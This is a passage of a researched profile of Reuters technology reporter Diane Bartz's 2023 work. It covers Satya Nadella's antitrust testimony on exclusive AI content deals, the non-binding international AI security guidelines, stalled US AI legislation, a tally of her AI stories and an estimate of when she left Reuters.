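Bartz (2023) reported in *Microsoft CEO says tech giants battling for content to build AI* that Nadella was more worried about exclusive rights to content than about computing power, which he said was not the problem because Microsoft was willing to pay for servers. He said publishers were telling him that Google would pay them for an exclusive deal and that Microsoft would have to match it.

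Nadella compared these agreements with the early distribution deals in search, which were at the center of the trial. The government said Google illegally paid $10 billion a year to companies such as Apple and AT&T to make it the default search engine on their devices. Default deals take away a rival's route to users, while exclusive content deals could take away content the rival needs to build its product. In both cases, the harm to competition depends on how much of the market the deals cover and whether rivals have good alternatives.

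Nadella's testimony wasn't enough to show that the content deals were illegal. He ran a competitor that would benefit from limits on Google, and the trial was about search. Google's lawyer, John Schmidtlein, argued that Microsoft had caused its own problems by investing too little in Bing and missing the shift to mobile phones. Even when Bing was the default on some phones, he said, users mostly bypassed it for Google. Judge Amit Mehta asked why Apple would switch to Bing if it was the weaker product. Bartz suggested that the question showed interest in Google's argument that it had won through quality, but Mehta ruled against Google the following year.

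### An international agreement without binding rules

In late November, Bartz and Raphael Satter reported that the United States, Britain and 16 other countries had agreed on guidelines for making AI "secure by design", meaning that developers should consider security from the start instead of adding it once a product is on sale. The 20-page document recommended protecting data from tampering, checking software suppliers, monitoring AI systems for abuse and releasing models only after suitable security tests.

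Jen Easterly, who ran the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told Reuters it was important that so many countries had agreed to put security ahead of speed to market and lower costs. Bartz and Satter described the agreement in Insurance Journal as non-binding and mostly general, one of a series of government initiatives on AI, few of which had "teeth". It covered hackers taking over AI systems, but not how companies gathered their training data or which uses of AI were appropriate.

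President Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October, but the reporters noted that a polarized Congress had made little headway on legislation. Beier and MacCarthy (July 2026) were still calling on Congress to act in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. They wrote that policy had swung between promotion, industry self-regulation and strict approval before release. The government had made voluntary agreements with leading AI companies that let it test their models, but officials deleted the announcement of the newest agreements within days at the White House's request, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT.

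### How much of her work was about AI

Insurance Journal lists 20 stories with Bartz's byline from February to December 2023. Six are about AI, nine about the antitrust cases against Google and Amazon, and five about privacy or consumer protection. None of the previous ten, from June 2022 to January 2023, are about AI. The change mostly reflects the news, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022.

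The categories also overlap. The OpenAI investigation was a consumer protection matter, and Nadella testified in an antitrust trial. If those two stories were counted in the other categories, only four of the 20 would be classified as AI stories.

The list of 20 stories also leaves out at least a third of her known AI stories from 2023, including those on Altman's testimony, the White House commitments and the July hearing. The count is good evidence that AI became a regular part of her work that year, but it doesn't measure the share of her time she spent on AI.

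### Leaving Reuters

The last story in the Insurance Journal list ran on December 11, 2023, but it may not have been her last for Reuters. The magazine also listed none of her stories for seven weeks that August and September, when she was still at the agency.

The Talking Biz News notice that Bartz was leaving is undated, but its post number, 167266, suggests that it appeared in roughly early February 2024. *Antitrust reporter Papscun departing Bloomberg Law* (Roush, 2023) is post 162548, from October 25, 2023, and *Cantrill departing Bloomberg after five years* (Roush, 2024) is post 169367, from March 21, 2024. The estimate assumes that post numbers rose at a steady rate between those dates.

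This is only an estimate. Websites often use the same series of numbers for images and unpublished drafts, so the numbers can rise faster in some weeks than in others. The notice may also have appeared before or after her last day at work. It doesn't give a reason for her departure or name a new employer.
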